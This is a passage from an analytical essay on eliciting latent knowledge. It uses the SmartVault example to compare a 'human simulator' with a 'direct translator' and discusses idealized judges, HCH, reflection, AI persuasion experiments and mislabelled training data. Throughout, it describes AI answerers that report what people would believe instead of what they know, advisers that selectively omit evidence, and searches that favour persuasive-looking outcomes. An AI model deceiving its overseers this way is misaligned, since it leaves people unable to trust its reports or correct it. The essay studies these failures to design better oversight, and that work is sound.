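Suppose, using invented figures, the person thinks that 990 of 1,000 such plans leave the diamond safe, 9 lead to a visible theft and 1 leads to a theft hidden by a faked image. The video shows the diamond, so the person rules out the 9 visible thefts. That leaves 991 plans, of which 990 are safe, so the diamond has a 99.9% chance of being safe.

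With four more cameras, the person might think that only one plan in a million fakes all five at once. If all five show the diamond, the person's probability that it is there rises to about 99.9999%. But if the planner has searched for plans that look good on all five cameras, it may have found that one plan. The person would then be just as wrong as before and much more confident, because their probabilities describe how often such plans occur, not how often the search picks them.

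The person in the formula never makes a mistake in reasoning, so HumanAnswer is better than the answer of a real labeller, who might miss a shadow in the corner of the screen. But HumanAnswer can still be wrong if the video would mislead even a perfect reasoner. Like any human simulator, the formula also leaves out the AI's own conclusion about the diamond.

Christiano contrasts this with a second formula, in which a prime marks the AI's version of each term:

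IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

Here the AI does the inference in its own model, and *c* converts the result into the person's terms. For example, *c* might group moving fragments into the objects that people recognise. If the AI recognises that this series of actions opens a door and loops the camera feed, it may put the probability that the diamond is safe at 2%, while the person puts it at 99.9%. Answer would then report that the diamond is almost certainly gone. The second formula describes a direct translator, which gives the answer the designer wants, but unlike the first formula, it requires somebody to specify *c*.

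Even a perfect *c* discards information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, *c* can report that Alice is sick but not why. Christiano tentatively thought this was probably tolerable, because events people don't understand harm them only through consequences they do understand. He worried less about missing concepts than about misleading observations.

### When informing the judge changes the answer

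The definition has another flaw, even if the designer can specify *I*. Suppose a pipe behind the vault is leaking and nobody has noticed. The owner asks, "Does anyone know about the leak?" The true answer is no, but a fully informed *H* would know about the leak and say yes. That answer is true in the situation where *H* is informed, but the owner asked about the actual situation, so the definition gives the wrong answer.

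Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this kind of mistake. A philosopher commits the fallacy by defining a statement by what would happen if some condition held, and overlooking that the condition would change whether the statement is true. The chameleon that turns green under the light needed to see it is an example. Shope illustrated the fallacy with theories of knowledge by six philosophers, including Firth, and also found it in Rawls's definition of "good" and in some ideal-observer theories.

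Telling *H* where the diamond is doesn't move it, so the definition still works for many questions about the vault, provided *H* has no time to act on the information. But telling *H* can change the answers to questions about what people know, and some of these matter a great deal for safety. One example is "Is the owner mistaken about the diamond?" If *H* is the owner, the fully informed *H* isn't mistaken about anything in the vault and would say no, even when a faked image has deceived the actual owner. The definition would therefore fail on a question that someone worried about deception would probably ask.

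A related, more general argument concerns antirealism about truth, which defines a true statement as one that a suitably informed and rational enquirer would believe. By this definition, the statement that no such enquirer exists can't be true, because an enquirer who existed and was suitably informed would not believe it. The definition thus seems to prove that such an enquirer exists and, since definitions hold necessarily, that one must exist. *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy* (2014) concludes that such arguments are valid only on controversial metaphysical assumptions, some of which an antirealist can reject. Other philosophers think that no definition of this form can avoid every version of the fallacy without a radical change to logic. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the wrong answer in the leak example is enough to show that the definition needs repair.

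### Asking the informed person for advice

The natural repair is to ask an informed *H* about the situation of the uninformed *H*. Peter Railton, who objected to holding the judges fixed as people are now, built this into his account of what is good for a person. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his essays, quotes the main thought experiment. An ordinary person, A, gains complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and becomes A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself.

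A+, the fully informed version of A, may want something different for himself than he would want for A, because the two may have little in common. Suppose A is a labourer who never went to school, and A+ has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. A+ may want to spend the evening on a proof, but this is a poor guide to how A should spend it. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the ill Lonnie to want clear liquids, whatever he would choose to drink himself.

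Rosati (1995) calls accounts like this "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Michael Smith proposed a similar "advice model", and Southwood adapts it to contractualism, which explains right and wrong by what people would agree to under suitable conditions.

When applied to facts, the adviser version gives the right answer about the leak. Informed *H* considers the actual situation, in which nobody has noticed the leak, and tells uninformed *H* "no". When asked whether the owner is mistaken, the adviser says "yes, you are". The adviser avoids the conditional fallacy in both cases, as long as the question is about the actual situation and the adviser is not part of it. If the advice reaches the owner, some answers become false, such as "you will never learn of the theft" when the owner reads and believes it. Any honest answerer would have this problem, so it isn't a fault in the definition.

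The adviser doesn't solve the problem of choosing *I*, because somebody still has to decide what the adviser knows. The adviser also adds a difficulty, because Railton asked what A+ would *want*, and an adviser who cares about the owner might want him to believe that the diamond is safe, even if it isn't, until he has recovered from heart surgery. Rosati makes a similar point about theories of a person's good, since some things a fully informed person would want herself to want may not be part of her good. The designer can rule out kind lies by requiring the adviser to report what is the case. The definition then becomes "what someone who knows the answer and reports it honestly would report", which assumes both knowledge and honesty.

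An adviser who has learned a lot of unfamiliar physics must also put the answer in terms the owner understands. In Christiano's second formula, *c* does this, so the adviser is a human acting as a direct translator.

### Why idealize at all?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that philosophers who think our responses *make* things valuable can't use the natural justification for improving the judge, which is that good conditions help people track something that doesn't depend on them. For example, someone who wants to know the time trusts a person reading a working watch in good light more than a person squinting at a broken one, because the first person is more likely to be right. But if our responses make things valuable, there is no independent value for the improved judge to track. Idealizing the judge only to make the theory match our convictions would be ad hoc.

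The natural reason to prefer the informed person's answer about the diamond is that she is more likely to be right about where it is. But if that is the reason, the diamond's location explains why her answer is correct. The definition reverses this order of explanation, as Euthyphro's account of piety does.

The case for idealizing is stronger for the panel of patients deciding whether a medicine is safe enough. Patients misled by a leaflet are judging a medicine that doesn't exist, and accurate information lets them judge the real one. Some philosophers answer Enoch this way, or point out that we specify good light for judging colours even if colours depend on our responses. *On the limits of idealized values* argues instead that a person's hypothetical selves have no authority over what she values unless she chooses to give it to them.

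### A person who consults copies of themselves

The proposals so far improve the judge by adding facts. Christiano also described a judge who gets only more thinking. In his recursive construction *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a person answers a question within a time limit, such as an hour, but may put smaller questions to copies of herself. Each copy has the same limit and may consult further copies. Let *H*₀(*q*) be the person's answer to question *q* when she works alone, and let *H*ₙ(*q*) be her answer when she can consult copies that answer according to *H*ₙ₋₁. If *H*ₙ(*q*) settles on one answer as *n* grows, that answer is HCH.

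It works well on some questions. Suppose the owner has 1,024 maintenance logs, far too many to read in an hour, and asks whether any of them records someone moving the camera. The person gives half the logs to one copy and half to another, and each copy does the same. After ten divisions, each copy at the bottom has one log to read. Everyone above the bottom level then answers "yes" if either of the two copies below them did. The whole tree has 2,047 people, including the one at the top. The regress stops because each question is smaller than the one before, until one person can answer it.

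The definition does not guarantee that questions get smaller. If a person always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply, the final answer is just *H*₀'s answer. If we drop the bottom level and only require that her answer agree with her copies' answer, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the requirement. If a person always contradicts her copies, her answer never settles, because it flips each time *n* increases by one. The designer can avoid these cases by fixing *n*, but then the answer may depend on the number chosen.

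Small errors also add up. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a log, independently of the others, the chance that the copies read all 1,024 logs correctly is about 36%. The usual remedy is to have three people read each log and take the majority view. But three exact copies of one person with the same log will make the same mistake, so the readers must differ or read under different conditions.

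The vault question is harder for a different reason, which is that no copy has been in the room. The person might divide "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" into "Does the video show it there?" and "Is the video genuine?" One copy can answer the first by watching. The second leads to questions about whether anyone touched the lens or altered the feed. Each branch ends with a copy who takes some evidence at face value or says she can't tell. A billion copies watching the same faked video could at best reach HumanAnswer, the verdict of a perfect reasoner who has seen that video.

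HCH becomes more promising if *I* includes the predictor's computation, because the copies could then divide up the predictor's internal variables and try to work out what each one represents. Nobody has to know the answer already, and the computation contains the information about the theft if the predictor represents it. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the code that runs a simulation of our universe. Civilization might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the universe's laws, but people who could watch the code run might recognise much sooner which parts correspond to familiar things.

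It is hard to say how the copies would recognise this. Suppose a copy finds a variable that is high when the diamond is safe and low when someone visibly steals it. The variable might represent "the diamond is on the pedestal" or "a viewer will see a diamond". The copies have to find or construct cases where these differ, and then decide which case is which. Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any such model, rather than just hoping it would be obvious. A team of people or a tree of consultations had to be able to carry out the procedure given enough time, and they hadn't found one that qualified. So with the computation included, the regress ends with the copies recognising the right correspondence, and nobody has specified how they would do that.

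### Keeping the equivalence without using it as a definition

One reply gives up on defining the right answer but keeps its connection with what informed people would say. Setting aside cases like the leak, a fully informed and sincere person would say that the diamond is on the pedestal if and only if it is. A circular statement can still be informative. The equations *x* = *x* and *x* = 10 − *x* both have *x* on each side, but the first is true of every number and the second only of 5. The equivalence might likewise rule out some answers.

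Suppose we ask an answerer whether the diamond is there, and then what a fully informed person would say about it. Requiring the two answers to match rules out an answerer that says "safe" to the first question and "she would say it is gone" to the second, but it doesn't rule out the human simulator the designer is worried about. When a thief has faked the video, a direct translator answers "gone" both times and passes. A human simulator answers "safe" both times and also passes, because a labeller who trusts the video expects a better-informed person to agree with it.

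*On the limits of idealized values* defines its target, idealizing subjectivism, with the phrase "if and only if, and because". The reply keeps the "if and only if" but drops the "because". This is enough to instruct people. A labeller told to "answer as you would if you had been in the room" understands that the question is about the diamond, not about how convincing the footage is. But the instruction works because she already knows what it is for a diamond to be somewhere, and it gives her no more evidence.

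### Ruling out answers the AI knows to be worse

Christiano and colleagues don't define the intended answer for every question. They ask only that the AI never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer. To show that a training method fails by this standard, a critic has to describe a case with three features:

1. The AI understands the question. It would be enough that the AI can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
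2. The answer is clearly wrong, about something concrete that people understand, and not a borderline case.
3. The AI knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

A human simulator fails on the faked image, because the predictor's computation tracks the theft and "gone" is clearly a better answer than "safe". This judgment doesn't depend on what a fully informed person would say, so it doesn't require choosing *I*.

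The standard is deliberately lenient about unclear questions. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask whether there was miasma in the room. A fully informed person would say that miasma doesn't exist, which is true but doesn't help someone decide whether to enter the room. Christiano and colleagues would rather have the AI say that miasma was present, because something real was making people ill in the way miasma was thought to. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, they wouldn't want the AI to say this, because the match with miasma would be a coincidence. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy and wouldn't reject a training method over a case like this.

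The standard doesn't require a full explanation either. Suppose someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, using a technique that people don't understand. The AI may say that the chair looks the same for reasons it can't explain to them, but it must not say that the same chair has been there all along. This would be enough for the vault's owner, who only needs a reason to reject the plan.

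The standard's weak point is the word "knows", which Christiano and colleagues don't define. They offer signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the AI's computation that reliably varies with the diamond's location and improves the AI's predictions for that reason, but they leave the final decision to human judgment. This is reasonable in a thought experiment, where the author stipulates both where the diamond is and what the predictor has represented, but nobody can stipulate either for a real system. The standard is therefore useful for rejecting training methods in thought experiments, but not for grading a particular answer.

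They also suggest a version for grading, in which a person compares the AI's answer with an alternative and penalises it only if it is unambiguously worse. This avoids punishing an honest answerer for harmless differences in wording. Probabilities are harder to grade this way, because even if the diamond turns out to be safe, a 10% forecast that it would be wasn't necessarily a worse answer than a 90% one. Their solution is to have the AI describe one possible outcome at a time, with the diamond either there or gone. But the grader is a labeller watching a video. If the video is a good enough fake, she will confidently penalise the answer "gone", so this kind of grading is safe only where her confidence is justified.

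## Defining the right answer as what a person would conclude after reflection

A designer who can't list what a fully informed person should know might describe a process instead. The person starts as she is today, then investigates, argues with people, learns new subjects and changes her mind for as long as she needs to. The right answer is then whatever she concludes at the end. This is another *idealized judgment*, meaning what a person would conclude under improved conditions, such as more information, time or help. The approach is attractive because she works out which facts are relevant along the way, so nobody has to choose them in advance.

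But she can't read everything at once, and what she reads in the first year affects what she looks for in the second. If different reading orders lead to different conclusions, the definition gives no answer until the designer chooses an order, much as the designer would otherwise have to choose the facts.

### Proposals for extrapolating values

The best-known proposals of this kind concern what to want, and only indirectly what is the case. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, it is much harder to say what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like.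 He would need years of education first, and Yudkowsky expects that Fred would write different AIs in different branches of history.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this idea to everyone. A powerful AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where their extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the estimate. *Spread* is how unpredictable the outcome is. *Muddle* is how far a person's extrapolated wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the outcome to the person as he is now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather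 than guess.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made a related idea more precise. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the construction as a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever scoring of outcomes the brain produces. The definition is exact even if nobody runs the model, just as "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰" is an exact number that nobody can compute. The AI would have to estimate the result, and people would have no way to check its estimate. Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that didn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, and did not think it solved the problem of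 controlling AI.

In an appendix to the report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues describe a more gradual version, in which a person reflects by living her life. She considers the possible versions of herself tomorrow and chooses the one she would most like to hand the decision to. She judges only things she understands, such as whether that version has eaten or missed a meal. Tomorrow's version chooses the next delegate in the same way. After many handovers, the last delegate may understand matters that the first could not, and the AI picks an action by predicting how much this last delegate would like it. The prediction can be rough, because the AI mainly has to keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they have decided what they want.

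### What changes when the question is factual

All these proposals take answers to factual questions from a source other than the person's reflection. In the story of the boxes, the AI already knows that the diamond is in box B, and uses this to work out what Fred would want. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, makes this explicit by first requiring that people know everything the AI knows. If we asked these extrapolated people where the diamond is, they would repeat the AI's estimate, and thinking faster and growing up together would add nothing to it.

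The brain in the 2012 construction has the opposite problem, because it has centuries to think but no camera in the vault. A faked video would mislead it just as it would mislead the copies in HCH. The chain of delegates does get information from outside, because each delegate questions an AI about the people she might choose. But Christiano and colleagues assume in that appendix that someone has already trained the AI to answer honestly, so the chain is circular as a definition of an honest answer.

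Reflection is more useful when the person already has the evidence and lacks only time. A mathematician with fifty years to spend on a proof would probably find a sign error that a referee with only a week missed. In the diamond example, the person has to be able to investigate, and then her conclusion depends on what she finds and who tells her about it.

Reflection may also never settle on an answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) consider defining an AI's proper behaviour by the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and help in avoiding her biases. Philosophers call this "reflective equilibrium". Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of many parts of the brain rather than a rational core surrounded by errors. If they are right, some questions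 of value may have no answer under this definition, whereas the diamond has a location even if the person never makes up her mind about where it is.

### The order in which evidence arrives

Let *s*₀ be the person's state of mind at the start, and let *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ be the things she meets, in order. Each one changes her state by some rule *U*, so that

*s*ᵢ = *U*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

and her verdict on question *q* is *J*(*q*, *s*ₙ). The verdict is a function of the person and the whole ordered sequence. Reflection is *path-dependent* if the same items in a different order can produce a different verdict.

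A perfect reasoner's verdict doesn't depend on the order in which she considers the evidence. Suppose that six independent pieces of evidence bear on whether the diamond is in the vault. Three are each three times as likely to turn up if the diamond is there as if it isn't, and the other three favour the opposite conclusion equally strongly. A reasoner who starts at even odds multiplies them by 3 for each favourable piece and divides them by 3 for each opposing one. She ends at even odds whichever pieces she considers first, because the order of these steps doesn't change the result.

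Now suppose she discounts evidence that conflicts with her current opinion. An item against the side she leans towards counts at only about 1.7 to 1 (the square root of 3), and every other item counts in full. If she meets the three favourable items first, her odds rise to 27 to 1, and the opposing items then lower them only to about 5 to 1.

| Order of the six items | Perfect reasoner | Person who discounts conflicting items |
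|---|---|---|
| Three for, then three against | 50% | 84% |
| Three against, then three for | 50% | 16% |
| Alternating, starting with one for | 50% | 84% |
| One for, three against, two for | 50% | 50% |

An adviser who had to show her all six items could still get her to 84% by choosing which came first.

Training in careful thought does not reliably remove effects of this kind. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in different orders to more than 300 philosophers and to comparison groups of other academics and non-academics. In one pair, someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle either by switching it onto a track where it will kill one person or by pushing one person into its path. People who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order effects were about as large among philosophers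 as in the other groups. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. Neither this nor expertise on the issue reduced the effects. However, the pause was short and the questions were moral. The experiments show that order affects how professional philosophers answer a questionnaire, but not whether a year of thought would remove the influence of their first impression or build on it.

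### When reflection changes the judge

The process may also change the person so much that she is no longer the one whose judgment the designer wanted. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, examined the idea that the best life for someone is the one she would choose if she knew what all her possible lives were like. To know this fully, she would have to experience them. But part of what it is like to live in an Amish community, for example, may be not knowing other ways of life from the inside. Someone who has already sampled a hundred lives can't have that experience. Sobel considered making her forget each life before starting the next, and then restoring all the memories at once. But a person who suddenly remembered a hundred lives might not compare them sensibly.

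Rosati raised a related objection to ideal advisers. A person may need different traits and capacities to appreciate some of the information, and acquiring them changes what she cares about. She then becomes someone quite different, and it isn't clear why that person's reactions should settle what is good for the original person.

*On the limits of idealized values* groups the difficulties for such theories into circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Indeterminacy arises because a person could reflect in many reasonable ways, and her present attitudes may not single one out. Passivity is the mistake of waiting for a hypothetical process to reveal one's values when a person must do some of the work herself. The essay accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, but otherwise grants their hypothetical selves only the authority that people choose to give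 them.

These objections are weaker for facts. If the vault's owner spends ten years studying camera fraud, she may become a different person with different friends and tastes, but that doesn't count against her opinion of the video, which has improved. She needs to be accurate about the diamond, whether or not she still resembles the woman who bought it. However, she can decide only how much to trust her reflection, not how much authority it has over where the diamond is.

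### An adviser who chooses what to show

An adviser who can leave things out has more power than one who can only choose the order. Suppose a judge reasons perfectly but trusts the adviser to show her everything relevant, and the adviser shows her only the three favourable items out of the same six. Her odds rise from even to 27 to 1, or about 96%, although the full evidence supports no more than 50%. Every item is true, so checking the adviser's statements individually would reveal nothing wrong.

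More evidence makes this worse. With ten items on each side, showing her only the favourable ten would move her odds to 59,049 to 1. Longer reflection may uncover more of the truth, but it also gives the adviser more evidence to select from.

A judge who knew that there were six items, and that the adviser would show every favourable one, could infer that the missing three were unfavourable and return to even odds. But in a real investigation she doesn't know how many items exist. The omissions also don't have to be deliberate. If training rewards an AI for explanations that people accept, it can learn to leave out inconvenient facts simply because explanations that included them were rewarded less.

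### How far AI can move a human verdict

Researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI changes what people think. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

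| Human persuaders | Shift beyond the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

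The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Its messages had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

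The last result is the most troubling for a definition based on reflection, because these participants appear to have accepted true and false claims alike. A person who rejected false claims as she went along could talk to an adviser who makes many claims and come out better informed.

The shifts also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So a designer who asks people for their conclusion on the day of the conversation will get a different answer from one who waits several months. Time might correct much of the persuasion, provided the adviser doesn't keep persuading them. The experiment couldn't show whether anyone moved closer to the truth, because it asked about policies, which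 mix facts with values. In a further experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and professional fundraisers about 7 pence more, so the effect is not limited to survey answers.

### Searching for the most approved outcome

In those experiments, someone told the AI to persuade. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) that a search can produce persuasion without that instruction. Suppose an AI searches a vast number of possible futures and picks the one that people would rate highest after examining it. As with the videos in the SmartVault, the search favours futures that do best on the features people notice, including futures that only seem good. Armstrong called these *marketing worlds*. A *siren world* is one that a hostile designer has made attractive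 to hide something terrible.

In a simple model, searching through more futures raises persuasiveness much more than quality. Suppose a future's approval score is the sum of its real quality and how persuasive it is beyond that quality. The two vary independently on bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 3 for persuasiveness. Quality then accounts, on average, for one tenth of a high approval score, because its variance is 1 and persuasiveness has a variance of 9. On average, the best-rated of 1,000 futures will be about 1.0 units above average in quality and 9.2 above in persuasiveness. With a million futures, those figures rise to about 1.5 and 13.8.

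In this model, searching harder still helps a little. The result is worse if making a future seem good uses resources that could have made it good, since quality may then fall as approval rises. Asking for approval after long reflection changes what *P* measures but doesn't remove it, so the search selects futures that remain persuasive under long reflection. Armstrong suggested searching less and accepting something good enough from a modest number of candidates. This limits the damage but gives up most of what a powerful search could offer.

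### Safeguards for the judge

One safeguard is to accept a verdict only if the person would reach it by many different routes. Christiano and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to devote her life to making paperclips. When she looks back, she finds nothing wrong. But she might have seen many other advertisements instead, and beforehand she had no preference among them. In nearly all of these possible histories, she doesn't care about paperclips. An AI that compared the histories could reject the unusual one without understanding how the advertisement worked.

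They call this their best guess and describe a case where it fails. If people slowly lost their minds in any atmosphere except the ordinary one, most of the histories an AI considers might end in madness, and the sane verdict would look like the product of manipulation. They would let arguments override the average, such as the argument that people reason best in conditions like those they are adapted to, but someone would still have to judge those arguments.

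Agreement among routes is also weak evidence if the routes share a source of error. Suppose each of ten routes has a 10% chance of ending in a mistake of its own. If these mistakes are independent, all ten routes will almost never be wrong together. Now add a 5% chance of something that misleads every route, such as a bias common to all humans or a forged document that everyone reads. A single route is then wrong 14.5% of the time. When all ten routes agree, they are wrong about 13% of the time, so requiring unanimity barely lowers the error rate. In the vault example, every route that begins with the faked video shares its error.

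A designer could instead restrict who may speak to the person. The brain in the 2012 construction is an extreme case, since no outside persuader can reach it. Yudkowsky objects to extrapolating someone who makes her decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people normally improve partly through one another. Isolation creates another problem for questions of fact. Only the predictor has worked out what happened to the diamond, so a rule that keeps the AI away from the judge also keeps the judge from learning the answer. A narrower rule would exclude anyone who gains from a particular verdict. Christiano and colleagues propose a similar rule for evaluating futures, under which the person who rates a future should not be one of the people living in it, so that an AI can't raise the rating by making those people easy to please.

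Reflecting in short steps lets the person approve each change before it happens, which protects her against sudden conversions but not against steady drift. If each day's conversation raises her odds on a claim by 1%, she is unlikely to notice on any given day. After a year, her odds will have gone from 1 to 1 to about 38 to 1, further than the adviser with three favourable items could take her. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors in the chain of delegates could add up. They reply that people already run this risk, since everyone's future opinions depend on choices made by earlier and less wise versions of themselves. That is a fair defence of living by such a chain, but a weaker defence of treating its final conclusion as correct by definition.

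The remaining safeguard is to give the judge two advisers who argue opposite sides. In the example of the six items, the second adviser shows the three that the first left out, and the judge correctly returns to even odds, though she still doesn't know where the diamond is. If the second adviser finds only one of the three, she is still at 9 to 1, or 90%, so the advisers need to be about equally able. Irving and Askell expect debate to improve the judgment of someone who corrects her biases when they are pointed out, but to worsen it if she welcomes arguments for her prejudices. They suspect that debate does harm below some threshold of ability, but they describe this as an intuition.

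Some evidence suggests that an opponent limits what an AI can do. In *This House Debates AI*, the language model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. This result can't be compared directly with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because the model is much older and the raters chose a winner instead of reporting how their own opinions changed. Both experiments measured who convinced people, so a judge who always sided with the more fluent speaker could produce the same results.

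### Why facts may be easier than values

If two routes end in different opinions about the diamond, at least one has gone wrong, and further evidence may show which. Suppose the selective adviser has left a judge at 27 to 1 in favour of a false claim, and she then runs independent tests that each favour the truth at 3 to 1. A perfect reasoner would reach even odds after three tests and 27 to 1 on the correct side after six. A judge who discounts conflicting evidence would need six tests to reach even odds and nine to reach 27 to 1, so her bias delays the right answer without preventing it. Two routes that end in different opinions about the good life may both have gone well. Questions of value also have no agreed equivalent of these tests, because people who disagree about what is good often disagree about what would count as evidence for it.

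But this advantage requires that the test results depend on whether the diamond is there, and that nobody has selected them. If every test goes through a faked camera feed, the same reassuring result will appear with or without the diamond. The tests then give no evidence either way, so her odds will still be 27 to 1 after a thousand of them.

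## Labelling only the questions humans can check

None of these definitions supplies a label for a question that nobody can check, and the simplest training plan does without such labels. The designer asks people to answer many questions and say how sure they are, then keeps only the answers people are confident about. The answerer trains on these checkable questions, and the designer relies on it to answer harder ones in the same way.

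Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the SmartVault to produce examples that people can check. People can follow its plans from the video and the list of actions, and when it tampers with a camera, it is clumsy enough that everyone notices. The training set therefore includes some correctly labelled tampering, and they hope the answerer will also report the skilful tampering of a stronger AI.

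Christiano called this plan the naive strategy in 2021. He described it for an AI that does a job, such as making money for its owner, and also answers questions about the world. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that executives have been in talks for a month, he wants to hear about the talks too. He wants the AI to answer questions with the same knowledge it uses for trading, not to explain why it made its decision.

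### Reasons for hope and doubt

Christiano contrasts an *intended policy*, which answers as honestly as the AI can, with an *instrumental policy*, which gives whatever answers get a low loss. When the loss measures agreement with human labels, the intended policy is the direct translator and the instrumental policy is the human simulator. The instrumental policy is a more general idea than the human simulator, because an answerer trained on some other score could learn to predict that score instead.

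The hope is that the AI will naturally learn the intended policy. It already has a model of the world, since it needs one for its job, and there may be a fairly simple way to put that model's contents into words. After seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers about such questions, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected capable models to generalise this way. "Answer as well as you can" also sounds like a simpler rule than "work out what a person would say, then say that".

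But the AI may have less to learn if it follows the longer rule. An AI that trades stocks probably already predicts what people will say and do, and could reuse those predictions to answer questions. To translate, it would have to learn how its own variables correspond to human words, which could take many rules if it doesn't represent the world in human terms. Designers can try to change which rule is easier to learn by adding penalties during training. Christiano's other main doubt concerns mistakes in the labels, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can matter.

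### What 200 wrong labels do

Suppose a designer has 10,000 labels for yes-or-no questions about the diamond, and 200 of them are wrong. In all 200 cases, glare makes the pedestal look empty and the labeller concludes that the diamond has gone. The predictor has the right answer every time. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator misses 2% of them because it correctly reports that the diamond is still there in those 200 cases. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the model towards the simulator.

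If the labeller instead made the 200 mistakes by occasionally pressing the wrong key, neither answerer could predict them, so both would miss the same 200 labels. If there were no mistakes, both would match every label. Either way, the data don't favour one answerer over the other. Astral Codex Ten says that the AI will then choose for inscrutable reasons of its own or effectively at random. If it chooses to say what the questioner believes, it may tell someone who asks for a brilliant insight that people he already dislikes cause all his problems.

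Real mistakes are often partly predictable. The table shows what happens when each answerer has to give a single answer.

| Where the wrong labels fall | Labels the human simulator misses | Labels the direct translator misses |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller errs on all of 200 videos with glare | 0 | 200 |
| The labeller errs on 80% of 250 videos with glare | 50 | 200 |
| The labeller errs on 40% of 500 videos with glare | 200 | 200 |
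| 200 random slips among all 10,000 videos | 200 | 200 |
| No wrong labels | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the most likely label for a video with glare is still the true one, so the simulator gains nothing by giving the labeller's mistaken answer. But if the answerer outputs probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, it gets a lower loss by assigning the true answer a probability of only 60% on these videos and nearly 100% on the others. It can do this only if it has learned what confuses the labeller.

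Enough such labels might overcome a built-in tendency towards translation. Suppose training favours whichever answerer gives the shortest total description of itself and the labels, measured in bits, and the translator takes 5,000 fewer bits to specify than the simulator. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a translator that treats the errors as random noise needs about 0.14 extra bits per label to account for them. A simulator that predicts every error needs none, so its total description becomes the shorter one after about 35,000 labels. *a problem and three ideas* says that even a small advantage will eventually dominate in a large enough dataset.

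### Cleaning the labels

Ordinary quality control removes the less harmful mistakes. Suppose two people label each of the 10,000 videos, each slips at random 1% of the time, and glare fools both on the same 200 videos. The designer keeps only the videos on which they agree. Random slips almost disappear, because both people would have to slip on the same video. But nearly all of the 200 glare mistakes remain, because the labellers agree on them, probably with confidence. The share of wrong labels falls from about 3% to 2%, but a simulator can predict almost all the mistakes that remain.

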